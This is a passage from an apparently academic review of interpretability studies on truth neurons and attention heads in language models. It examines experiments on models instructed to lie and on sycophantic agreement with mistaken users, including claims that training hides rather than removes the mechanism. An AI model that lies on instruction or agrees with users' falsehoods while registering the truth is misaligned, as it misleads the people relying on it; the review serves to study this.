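One criticism came from *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, in which Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the method to grammar. They traced BERT's choice between singular ("this", "that") and plural ("these", "those") determiners to just two neurons, so the method also finds influential neurons for behavior that isn't factual knowledge. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word often comes before plural nouns but does not require one, so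 the neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together. Suppressing the neurons changed the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether search methods find the same neurons for different wordings of a fact. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for any wording. For 77% of the facts they tested in Llama-3-8B, the overlap fell below their threshold under all three search methods. When they erased the neurons found for one wording of such a fact, the edit scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording but only 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40 but also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts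 ordinary text.

Li and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the grammar paper, keep neurons that recur across questions on unrelated subjects, rather than across wordings of one fact, as Dai and colleagues did. These questions have no fact in common, so a neuron that supports the true answer to many of them might respond to truth itself, or to something else the prompts share, such as their format.

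### How Li and colleagues select truth neurons

Li and colleagues use their two-option prompt with questions from the binary version of TruthfulQA. The probabilities of both answer letters come from the same run, so differences between prompts do not affect the comparison. They search feed-forward neurons and individual units in attention blocks, and call both "neurons".

They then score each neuron with integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive the output is to a neuron as its activation moves from a baseline to its actual value. Let $f$ be the probability of one of the letters, $n$ the neuron's activation on the prompt and $n_0$ its baseline activation. The score is

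$$\mathrm{Attr}(n \mid f) = (n - n_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(n_0 + \alpha(n - n_0)\big)}{\partial n}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves in a straight line from $n_0$ to $n$, and the derivative is the slope of the probability at each point. If nothing else in the model changes, the integral of these slopes is the total change in probability, $f(n) - f(n_0)$. With a baseline of zero, which Dai and colleagues used, this is exactly the effect of zero ablation on that prompt. Li and colleagues define the baseline as the neuron's activation on a baseline input, but do not specify that input.

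The slope at a neuron's actual activation could, on its own, understate the neuron's effect. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of the letter for "Canberra" from 0.60 to 0.95, and almost all of this rise happens in the first half of the path. The slope at the actual activation is then nearly zero, even though the neuron adds 0.35. Integrated gradients capture the whole rise. Li and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging the slope at 20 points along the path.

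This method is faster than ablating neurons one at a time because one backward pass gives the slopes for all the neurons at once. To get the full speedup, a researcher has to move many neurons along their paths together, and interactions between them can then make a neuron's score differ from the effect of ablating it alone. The scores are therefore best used to choose candidates, which the researcher then ablates.

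Each neuron gets one score for the true answer's letter and one for the false answer's. Li and colleagues subtract the second from the first:

$$D(n) = \mathrm{Attr}(n \mid f_{\text{true}}) - \mathrm{Attr}(n \mid f_{\text{false}})$$

A neuron that raises the probability of the "Canberra" letter by 0.12 and lowers that of the "Sydney" letter by 0.10 has a difference of 0.22. A neuron that raises both by 0.05, perhaps because it makes the model more likely to reply with a letter, has a difference of zero. The subtraction matters less when the model already follows the instruction. If the two letters together receive all the probability, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so $D$ is twice the score for the true answer.

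The selection then has four steps:

1. Keep only the questions that the model answers correctly. Li and colleagues reason that a model that cannot tell the true answer from the false one lacks the relevant knowledge, so its neurons would reveal nothing about truthfulness.
2. On each question, keep the neurons that pass a salience threshold, set as a percentage of the highest value among neurons of the same type.
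3. Keep the neurons that pass this threshold on at least 40% of the questions.
4. Test whether each neuron's average $D$ is above zero, with a correction for the large number of tests. To avoid using the same data twice, Li and colleagues select neurons on one half of the questions and run these tests on the other half.

Finally, they set all the selected neurons to zero at once and measure accuracy again. As a control, they zero the same number of neurons drawn at random from the whole model.

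### Results in six models

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after suppressing the neurons. The TruthfulQA figures are averages over ten runs, with the answers reshuffled each time. The last two columns cover TriviaQA and MMLU, which were not used to select the neurons. For each TriviaQA question, GPT-4.1 wrote a tempting false alternative to the correct answer. MMLU has four-option, exam-style questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the other two benchmarks.

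| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, random neurons | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67 → 58.59 | 65.91 | 63.51 → 62.90 | 62.10 → 62.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55 → 49.90 | 55.47 | 58.60 → 55.16 | 51.87 → 44.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76 → 49.38 | 51.42 | 60.07 → 59.46 | 50.81 → 28.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15 → 43.31 | 62.10 | 70.15 → 62.41 | 61.29 → 53.85 |
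| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06 → 50.04 | 58.46 | 63.39 → 52.09 | 45.21 → 44.73 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89 → 49.35 | 61.85 | 59.09 → 49.88 | 58.68 → 55.73 |

The best evidence for the view comes from Llama-3.1-8B. It has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, and zeroing 37 of them lowers its accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.8 percentage points, while zeroing 37 random ones changes it by less than 0.1. One objection to knowledge neurons, that suppressing the grammar neurons rarely changed the model's final choice, does not apply here, because at least 19% of the answers went from right to wrong. Accuracy also fell by more than 7 points on both TriviaQA and MMLU, so the neurons affect more than the questions that Li and colleagues used to find them.

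Suppressing the neurons reduced the probability of the correct letter by an average of 22.1% across the six models. The probability fell on a broadly similar share of questions in most TruthfulQA categories, though the effect was weaker for questions about which celebrity fits a description. In all six models, the neurons cluster in the middle layers, with smaller groups in later layers. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reports a similar pattern using a method that only reads activations. Most single feed-forward neurons predicted truthfulness no better than chance, but a small subset did much better, mainly in the middle and final layers. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes neurons associated with hallucinations, or invented facts.

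### Problems with the evidence

The split into two halves protects only the tests on individual neurons. Li and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for the final measurement on TruthfulQA, so its accuracy figures apparently include the questions they used to select the neurons. Reusing questions this way tends to exaggerate an effect. The results on TriviaQA and MMLU don't have this problem, and for Llama-3.1-8B the drop on those benchmarks is less than half the drop on TruthfulQA.

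The salience threshold is a more serious concern. Li and colleagues started at 20% for every model and adjusted it by hand until suppression made a "noticeable performance difference" without stopping the model from following instructions. The final values range from 1% for Qwen2.5-3B to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. Because they chose each threshold so that suppression would hurt performance, finding such neurons in all six models is weaker evidence than it appears. The counts in the table, such as 37 neurons in one model, also depend on the threshold, so they don't measure how concentrated truthfulness is. The experiment shows that these neurons matter together, but it doesn't test whether another few hundred neurons just below the threshold would matter as much.

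Li and colleagues report that the drop on TruthfulQA is statistically significant in every model, but their test compares ten runs on the same questions with the answers reshuffled. The test shows that the order of the answers doesn't cause the drop, but it doesn't establish that the drop would recur with new questions. This matters for OLMo-2-7B, whose accuracy fell by 1.4 points, less than the standard error of about 1.8 points for an accuracy near 50% on 790 questions.

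OLMo-2-7B is also the weakest case in other ways. Its initial accuracy was 50.8%, barely above chance, so many of the questions that passed the first filter may have been lucky guesses, and accuracy had little room to fall. On MMLU, however, suppressing the same 655 neurons cut accuracy by 22.7 points, to just above chance. If these neurons mainly supported truthfulness, one would expect a clearer effect on the benchmark that Li and colleagues used to find them. The pattern fits better with damage to an ability that four-option questions require, such as keeping track of the options.

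The random control doesn't rule this out. It samples neurons uniformly from every layer, whereas the selected neurons cluster in the middle layers and were chosen for their large effects on the output. A random neuron probably does very little on any given prompt. A fairer control would use influential neurons from the same layers. Li and colleagues also report the random control only for TruthfulQA, so it is unknown how much accuracy on MMLU would fall after zeroing 655 other neurons.

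A neuron could also pass every step of the selection without responding to truth if it helps the model to output the letter of whichever answer the model already ranks highest. On a question that the model gets right, this is the letter of the true answer, so $D$ is positive. On a question it gets wrong, the neuron supports the false answer and $D$ is negative, but the first filter discards these questions. Suppressing such neurons would lower accuracy on multiple-choice tests in any subject, which would look like a general effect on truthfulness. Computing $D$ on the questions that the model answers wrongly would help to separate the two explanations, because a neuron that tracks the truth should still support the true answer there, even if the rest of the model outweighs it.

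A preference for one letter could cause a similar problem. If a model prefers "A", it gets more questions right when the true answer is A, and those questions dominate the filtered set. A neuron that always promotes "A" would have a positive average $D$ on that set. Keeping only questions that the model answers correctly in both orders would prevent this, but the paper does not mention doing so or report how often the models chose each letter.

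The accuracies after suppression give some reason to take these possibilities seriously. Four of the six models end within 0.7 points of 50%, which is the score for guessing or for always giving the same letter. A model that preferred popular falsehoods should score well below 50%, but only Llama-3.1-8B does, at 43.3%. Li and colleagues nonetheless write that suppression pushes models towards untruthful answers. In the two largest models, accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points on the two benchmarks with two answer options, and by 3 points or less on MMLU, which has four. This could mean that the neurons help with choosing between A and B, although the benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty.

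### Learned gates for attention heads

Li and colleagues score neurons individually and zero the highest-scoring ones together. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) assess all of a model's attention heads at the same time in *Causal Head Gating*. They multiply the output of each head $h$ by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 ablates it. With the model's parameters fixed, an optimiser adjusts the gates so that the model predicts the correct text as well as possible. The gates should end up near 1 for heads that help and near 0 for heads that hurt.

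The difficulty is with heads that make no difference. Nothing pushes their gates in either direction, so a gate near 1 could belong to a vital head or to a useless one. To distinguish them, Nam and colleagues add a weak penalty and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

Here $y$ is the correct text for prompt $x$, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that increases with the gate, clipped so that the first term dominates. A positive $\lambda$ rewards high gates and a negative one rewards low gates. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then fit them twice more from that result, once with a positive $\lambda$ to get $G^+$ and once with a negative $\lambda$ to get $G^-$. A useless head's gate is high in $G^+$ and low in $G^-$, while a useful head's gate stays high in both and a harmful head's gate stays low in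 both.

| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little change |

Tests of the labels used four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and problems in mathematics, syntax and common sense. When heads were switched off in order of their scores, starting from the gates in $G^+$, the log-probability of the correct text fell for facilitating heads, rose for interfering heads and barely changed for irrelevant ones. Heads that activation patching had identified on other tasks also tended to have high facilitation scores.

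The method therefore finds heads with causal effects, and on some tasks these heads are a minority. About a quarter of the heads were facilitating for syntax and common sense, compared with 53% for mathematics. But the roles were unstable. When Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times with different random seeds, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. The share of a model's heads that were facilitating in all ten fits was at most 1.5% for syntax and between 18% and 38% for mathematics. For common sense, it was below 5% in three of the models and 19% in the fourth. The researchers conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

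Different fits may produce different short lists of facilitating heads that work equally well, which complicates the idea that particular heads support true answers. The score also differs from NIE, which measures the effect of one head while the rest of the model runs normally. A high gate in $G^-$ shows that a head matters after the optimiser has turned down many of the others.

Nam and colleagues also found that heads can be specific to the format of a prompt. They presented simple word tasks either through ten examples or through an instruction with one example, and fitted gates on five tasks to disable one format and preserve the other. On a sixth task, turning singular words into plurals, the gates that preserved the ten-example format lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% in that format and from 98% to 0% with instructions. A researcher who had tested only the instruction format might have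 wrongly concluded that the heads these gates suppressed store knowledge of plurals. The neurons that Li and colleagues selected may likewise be specific to the single multiple-choice format used to select them.

### Suppressing heads behind confident errors

None of those tasks requires a model to choose between a truth and a common falsehood. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, where they use the gates to look for heads that cause confident mistakes. Their method, CoCHI, aims to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 0.7. They measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

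CoCHI sorts a model's answers to four-option questions into four classes, by whether the answer is correct and whether its confidence is above or below 0.5. It needs at most ten examples from each class. Ren and colleagues then fit gates separately for each class, with the model's own answer as the target, so a head that facilitates confident errors is one that supports the wrong answer. They combine these heads with all the heads that do not facilitate confident correct answers, rank them by score, and set the top eight or ten to zero for every question. They chose the number of heads that gave the lowest expected calibration error without reducing accuracy by more than 1%.

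The table compares the MMLU results with those of temperature scaling, a standard method that divides all the logits by one number. Temperature scaling changes the model's confidence but never its choice of answer, so it leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Model | Heads suppressed | Accuracy, temperature scaling | Accuracy, CoCHI | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CoCHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 66.5% | 67.3% | 0.066 | 0.060 |
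| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 60.1% | 61.2% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 59.9% | 61.0% | 0.090 | 0.085 |

These gains in ECE are small compared with the variation between runs. They were larger on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.056 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.060 to 0.038 in Mistral-7B, while accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. Switching off ten of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B can therefore make its confidence somewhat more accurate. This result is useful, but it is weaker evidence about errors than the method's purpose suggests, because Ren and colleagues found a smaller improvement on confident errors than on correct answers given with low confidence.

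The choice of heads is also hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues call a head interfering if its gate is low when the penalty favours removal and high when it favours retention. Nam and colleagues call this pattern irrelevant. The ranking uses the larger of a head's two gate values. A head that Nam and colleagues would call interfering has two low values, so it ranks near the bottom and will rarely be suppressed.

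Their comparison of different masks is more informative about the first view. When they suppressed all the heads that facilitate confident errors in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and ECE rose to 0.47. A random mask lowered accuracy about as much, to 21.1%. Ren and colleagues call this mask "size-matched" without giving its size. It probably matches one of the larger masks, because suppressing ten random heads would be unlikely to have such a large effect. If so, the final ten-head version has no random control.

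Removing the heads behind confident wrong answers also made correct answers collapse, which suggests that the model needs largely the same heads to produce any answer. If some heads specialised in producing confident errors, removing them should have left most correct answers intact.

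## The case that attention heads control whether a model says what it registers as true

A model may answer a plain question correctly but give a false answer when the user asserts a falsehood or tells it to lie. According to the view that attention heads control this behavior, the model still registers the falsehood, meaning that its activations distinguish false claims from true ones, but later processing overrides that distinction before it affects the output. If so, changing a small number of heads should alter the model's answers in these cases and leave its answers to plain questions mostly intact.

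### False demonstrations and instructed lies

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the fullest case for this view and traces it partly to a 2023 study by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt. By Pandey's account, the researchers showed models several examples with wrong labels, then a new item to classify. Intermediate layers arrived at the correct label, but attention heads in late layers then copied the wrong label from the examples. The researchers called these late heads false induction heads, after induction heads, which repeat what followed an earlier occurrence of a pattern.

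In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to answer honestly or to lie about whether easy statements were true. They used only statements that a smaller model had judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. Their best honest prompts produced over 95% correct answers, and their best lying prompts often produced less than 5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so to score below 5% the model has to track the truth and invert it. When told to lie, the model was biased towards "False" unless the prompt supplied the start of its reply, such as "The statement is definitely".

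Probes suggested that the inversion happens around layer 23. Campbell and colleagues trained a probe on each head under the honest prompt and tested it under the lying prompt, and vice versa. In early and middle layers, some probes transferred with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell to as low as 10%, because what indicated "true" under one prompt indicated "false" under the other.

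They then copied attention activations from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time, at the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. To find which heads mattered, they patched all but one of the heads in these layers, leaving out each head in turn, and tested the model on 50 statements. Accuracy fell for only 46 of the omitted heads. On the full set of scientific facts, patching these 46 heads alone gave 83% correct answers, compared with 64% for all the heads in the five layers. Some of the other heads may therefore work against the honest answer.

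Patching the 46 heads also worked on other topics, with uneven results. It gave 72% correct answers about companies, compared with 98% under the honest prompt, and 40% about inventions, compared with 81%. The search tested single heads only in the five chosen layers, so heads in other layers might have a similar effect. Both runs contain the same statement and differ only in the instruction, so the search finds heads that carry the instruction or its consequences. It misses any that carry the statement's truth in the same way in both runs.

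Pandey cites a 2025 study of lying by Huan and colleagues in which intervening on twelve of 1,024 heads was enough to reduce lying to the model's baseline rate of hallucination. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) examine the inversion in Llama-3.1-8B in more detail, measuring the direction that separates true from false statements at every layer. This direction is almost the same under honest and lying prompts at first, but the two versions rotate apart from about layer 9 and are nearly opposite in late layers. Replacing the outputs of a handful of middle-layer heads in the honest run with their averages from lying runs produced most of the change in answers and also rotated the direction. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

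Yang and colleagues conclude only that the false answers and the rotation have a common cause. The rotation isn't specific to truth, because it also occurred when a model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint.

### How Pandey finds shared heads

Few users tell a model to lie. Pandey asks whether the same heads are involved when a model agrees with a mistaken user, and compares four pairs of prompts:

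| Pandey's name for the task | One prompt | The other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user believes that the answer is Sydney and asks whether this is correct | The user believes that the answer is Canberra and asks the same |
| Factual lying | Is it true or false that the answer is Sydney? | Is it true or false that the answer is Canberra? |
| Instructed lying | A dishonest assistant must assert that the answer is Sydney | An honest assistant must answer truthfully |
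| Opinion | Agreement with a contested claim, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza | Disagreement with such a claim |

We made up the Australian example for illustration. The actual questions come from TriviaQA and differ for each task. "Factual lying" is a misleading name, because the model only has to judge a statement, not lie.

For each task $t$, Pandey ranks every head $h$ by its write-norm:

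$$w_h^{(t)} = \left\| W_O^{h}\left(\bar v_h^{+} - \bar v_h^{-}\right) \right\|_2$$

Here $\bar v_h^{+}$ and $\bar v_h^{-}$ are the head's average outputs at the last token for the two kinds of prompt. The matrix $W_O^h$ converts them into what the head adds to the residual stream. The write-norm is the length of the average change in the head's contribution between the two kinds of prompt. It is quick to compute, but it isn't a causal effect, because a head can have a large write-norm even if the change doesn't affect what later layers compute. The write-norm resembles the size of $\delta_M$, one of the three factors in the bound on INT.

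Pandey then takes the top $K$ heads for each task, where $K$ is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so $K$ is 15, and two random lists of 15 would share about one head. The lists for sycophancy and factual lying share 13. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, these two lists share 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. The overlap between sycophancy and instructed lying is generally smaller, at 25% to 74% in seven models.

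Any two tasks normally share some heads. The overlap was four to seven times what chance would predict in comparisons with sentiment and topic tasks, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involve correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma-2-2B with another that also required judging correctness, the lists again shared 13 of 15 heads, but they shared only five when the replacement task didn't require that judgement.

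These results are good evidence that many of the same heads respond to falsehoods in both settings. They are weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the ranking doesn't depend on whether the model agrees with the user. A model that always corrected mistaken users could produce the same two lists. Heads that prepare a negative reply would also appear on both lists, since the right response to a falsehood is "no" in one task and "false" in the other. Pandey found that the shared direction in Gemma promotes words such as "none" and "nothing" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other.

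Ranking heads by activation patching tests their causal effects directly. Pandey did this in three small models and compared the top 15 heads for sycophancy with the top 15 for factual lying. The two lists shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. About 0.2 shared heads would be expected by chance in the Llama model, so even 3 is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is far less than the 21 of 32 that the write-norm lists share. Write-norm and patching effect had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.61, so write-norm is a rough substitute for patching.

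### Tracing connections between heads

Two tasks could involve the same heads but use them differently. Pandey therefore also used path patching, which changes what a head sends to one later head, or directly to the output, while holding other routes fixed. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 such connections on sycophancy and on factual lying had a correlation of 0.993. On the 216 connections common to all three lying-related tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from a different developer, they ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

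These figures support a shared mechanism better than the overlap between lists does, because path patching is an intervention. But a few very strong connections can produce a correlation near 1 even if the many weak ones differ. Pandey also reports that the shared heads restore 3.6 to 2,248 times as much of the original output as other heads do, depending on the model and task. The largest ratios are hard to interpret because a ratio becomes huge when its denominator is close to zero.

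Opinions show that two tasks can share heads without sharing a signal. In five models, many of the heads that rank near the top for factual correctness also do so for the opinion task, but there they write in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness. Ablating them changed agreement with opinions only slightly, increasing it in some models and decreasing it in others. Labelling a head by one task would miss what it contributes to another.

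### Silencing the shared heads

When Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, agreement with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. As a control, Pandey zeroed random heads with output matrices of the same size, which is a stricter test than Li and colleagues' control for truth neurons. Zeroing the shared heads shifted the logit difference by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for the matched heads. In Mistral-7B, the two shifts were much closer, at 0.45 and 0.31.

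The Gemma result suggests that the shared heads help the model resist a false claim, but that it can judge the same kind of claim without them. This is a little odd, since half of the ranking came from the true-or-false task and favoured heads whose outputs changed most between true and false statements. Perhaps other components carry the same information on that task, or perhaps the heads respond to a judgement that the model has already made elsewhere. It would help to know how often the altered model agrees with users who are right. If it now agrees with almost everyone, the heads may matter more for disagreeing with users than for recognising errors.

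In Qwen3-8B, the same selection method found heads with the opposite effect, which suppress the truthful answer instead of protecting it. The model initially agreed with every mistaken user in the test set, and zeroing its 25 shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on true-or-false statements stayed at 50%, but this is chance level on a balanced set, so it shows little about whether the model retained any knowledge.

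A head's effect can even change sign within a single model. Pandey ablated every attention head in Gemma-2-2B and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. Restoring two was enough to bring agreement with mistaken users back to at least its normal level. These heads reduce agreement in the intact model but increase it when no other heads are working. As with the heads outside the IOI circuit, a label such as "sycophancy head" only makes sense for a given state of the rest of the model.

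Feed-forward blocks are also involved. In Qwen2.5-72B, Pandey ablated 16 of them one at a time, and 14 changed what the shared heads wrote along the sycophancy direction. Several late blocks strongly changed the model's preference for agreeing but hardly affected the shared heads, so they must influence the output by another route. *H-Neurons* also attributes a form of over-compliance to feed-forward neurons.

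### Two 70-billion-parameter models

Llama-3.1-70B and its successor Llama-3.3-70B share the same base weights but differ in their later training. Pandey used them to test whether the heads matter in large models and whether training that reduces sycophancy removes them.

| Measurement | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with mistaken users | 39% | 3.5% |
| Shared heads among the top 72 | 57 | 51 |
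| Rise in agreement after mean-ablating the shared heads | 3.5 points | 3 points |
| Rise in agreement after projection ablation | 10.5 points | 27 points |
| Gap restored by patching in the shared heads | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| Gap restored by patching in random heads | 0.7% | −3.4% |

Mean-ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average, gave no clear evidence that either model needs the shared heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −10 to +17 points. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since the 57 heads are only about 1% of the total and other routes may make up for their loss. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if the heads didn't matter much. Ablating progressively larger groups would help to separate the two explanations. For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey argues that the starting rate of 3.5% left little room for change. But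 the rate could still have risen a lot, and it did rise under projection ablation.

Pandey's case at this scale therefore rests on other interventions. Projection ablation subtracts the part of the residual stream that lies along the sycophancy direction $d$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\,d, \qquad \|d\| = 1$$

Removing the direction shows that it affects the output, but not that these particular heads are responsible, because the intervention removes the direction whichever component wrote it. Patching in the heads' activations, which does test them, restored 13% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, far more than patching random heads did. Pandey's word "sufficient" is strong for an intervention that leaves most of that difference in place. Path patching also separated the shared heads from the rest, but in these models Pandey could trace only their direct effects on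 the output.

A similar pattern appears in a much smaller model, so scale may not be the whole explanation. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2-9B personas that agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Adding a persona's internal direction to a neutral run recovered 86% of the change in behaviour for warmth and 98% for approval-seeking, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from the persona runs caused less than 7% of the disruption that removing the whole layer did. A direction can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour that the model can also produce without it.

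### What alignment training changes

The comparison between the two Llama models is Pandey's main evidence that training can hide sycophancy without removing the underlying mechanism. Agreement with mistaken users fell by a factor of about eleven, but most of the shared heads remained. The additional preference training that turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr-7B instead made sycophancy 3.6 times as common, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks hardly changed.

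Pandey also trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The preferred replies corrected mistaken users and agreed with those who were right. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Before and after training, Pandey fitted a probe to distinguish right from wrong user claims and tested it on plain true and false statements. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one. Guessing would score 0.5. The score fell only from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. In a control run with randomly shuffled preferences, it changed even less.

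So sycophancy can change a great deal while the model's information about falsehoods stays roughly the same. This fits the idea of an override but doesn't identify the components responsible, because we would expect a model that learns to correct people to keep distinguishing true from false statements, whatever had made it agree with them before. The larger effect of projection ablation in Llama-3.3-70B is more informative, because it suggests that the newer model relies more on its information about falsehoods when it disagrees with a user.

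### Studies that find little overlap

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, reached a different conclusion about truth and sycophancy. In their dialogues, Gemma-3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B answers a question correctly, the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model either keeps its answer or retracts it. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to distinguish these two outcomes, and compared the probes with a "truthful" direction from earlier work on steering attention heads.

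About a third of the top 32 heads were the same for both. The average cosine between the directions was −0.22, on a scale from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones. Steering along the two directions also had different effects. In Gemma-3-4B, pushing activations along the truthful direction improved accuracy both before and after the challenge but did not reduce retractions. Steering against sycophancy did reduce them, from 40.7% to 34.4% of correct answers in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Pandey also cites work by Ying and colleagues in which probes for truth transferred poorly to sycophancy, scoring 0.59 to 0.62 on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing.

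Pandey offers two replies. In the first, Pandey argues that ordinary probes like those of Ying and colleagues also learn features specific to one task, whereas subtracting average activations isolates what the tasks have in common. Pandey reports that a sycophancy probe on this shared part detected false statements with a score of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B. However, the paper's appendix describes the probe as an ordinary logistic regression on the residual stream, so the explanation doesn't match the method very well. Transfer was poor in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a score of 0.61.

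Pandey replies to Genadi and colleagues that differences in prompt format hid the overlap, and that using identical templates for both tasks avoids the problem. But Pandey's templates are identical only within each task. Pandey uses the question "Am I correct?" in the sycophancy prompt and a request for a true-or-false judgement in the factual one.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from a more basic difference in what the studies compare. Genadi and colleagues compare dialogues in which the model gives in to a user's challenge with dialogues in which it doesn't give in to the same challenge, which should identify components related to giving in. Pandey compares users who are wrong with users who are right, regardless of how the model responds, which should identify components that respond to falsehood. They both call the result a sycophancy direction, but there is no strong reason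 to expect the two directions to match.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, also argue that Pandey's comparison likely finds heads related to truthfulness instead of the user's opinion. They used three prompts to separate heads that carry the opinion from heads that retrieve an answer. The plain prompt asks a four-option science question from MMLU. The deceptive prompt adds something like "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the correct letter changes from, say, D to B.

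The last two prompts both move the model's answer from D to B, but for different reasons. A head that matters in both cases probably helps to retrieve the answer. One that matters only in the deceptive case probably carries the opinion. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model followed every swap of labels and contents but gave in to at least one wrong opinion. They then patched activations from the plain run into each of the other runs and calculated

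$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the original letter minus that of the new one, and the target is the deceptive or label-swapped run. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. In the terms used earlier, this is PIE as a share of the total effect.

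In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the residual stream at the last token had almost no effect on the label-swapped run before layer 17. In the deceptive run it began to have an effect at around layer 12, so the user's opinion reaches that token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. Individual late heads had similar effects in both runs, with a correlation of 0.85, and probes could decode the model's upcoming answer from them. For early heads the correlation was only 0.26. The early heads that affected the deceptive run, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, carried the user's answer but not the correct one.

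Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with those from the plain run reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in the other two models, where replacing ten heads reduced the rate to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B. Zeroing is a harsher test because it also removes whatever else a head does. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy on deceptive prompts by up to 44 points, and zeroing any one head lowered accuracy on plain prompts by no more than 6 points. When Chen and colleagues ablated several heads together, they added them in order of this trade-off between the two accuracies, which favours a good combined result.

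The opinion heads seem to indicate which answer the user prefers without containing the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues moved these heads' outputs between unrelated questions, the probability of the first question's wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as when they moved the outputs of answer-retrieval heads. Opinion heads still worked when the user described the answer without using any of its words, so they don't just copy text. None of the top ten opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B met the usual criteria for an induction head, unlike false induction heads. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base model, but the effects of the strongest ones more than doubled after instruction training.

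### Whether the model prefers the correct answer first

"Override" suggests that a model first reaches the correct answer and then replaces it. For instructed lying, the probes and the rotating directions support something close to this. The evidence is more mixed for ordinary sycophancy.

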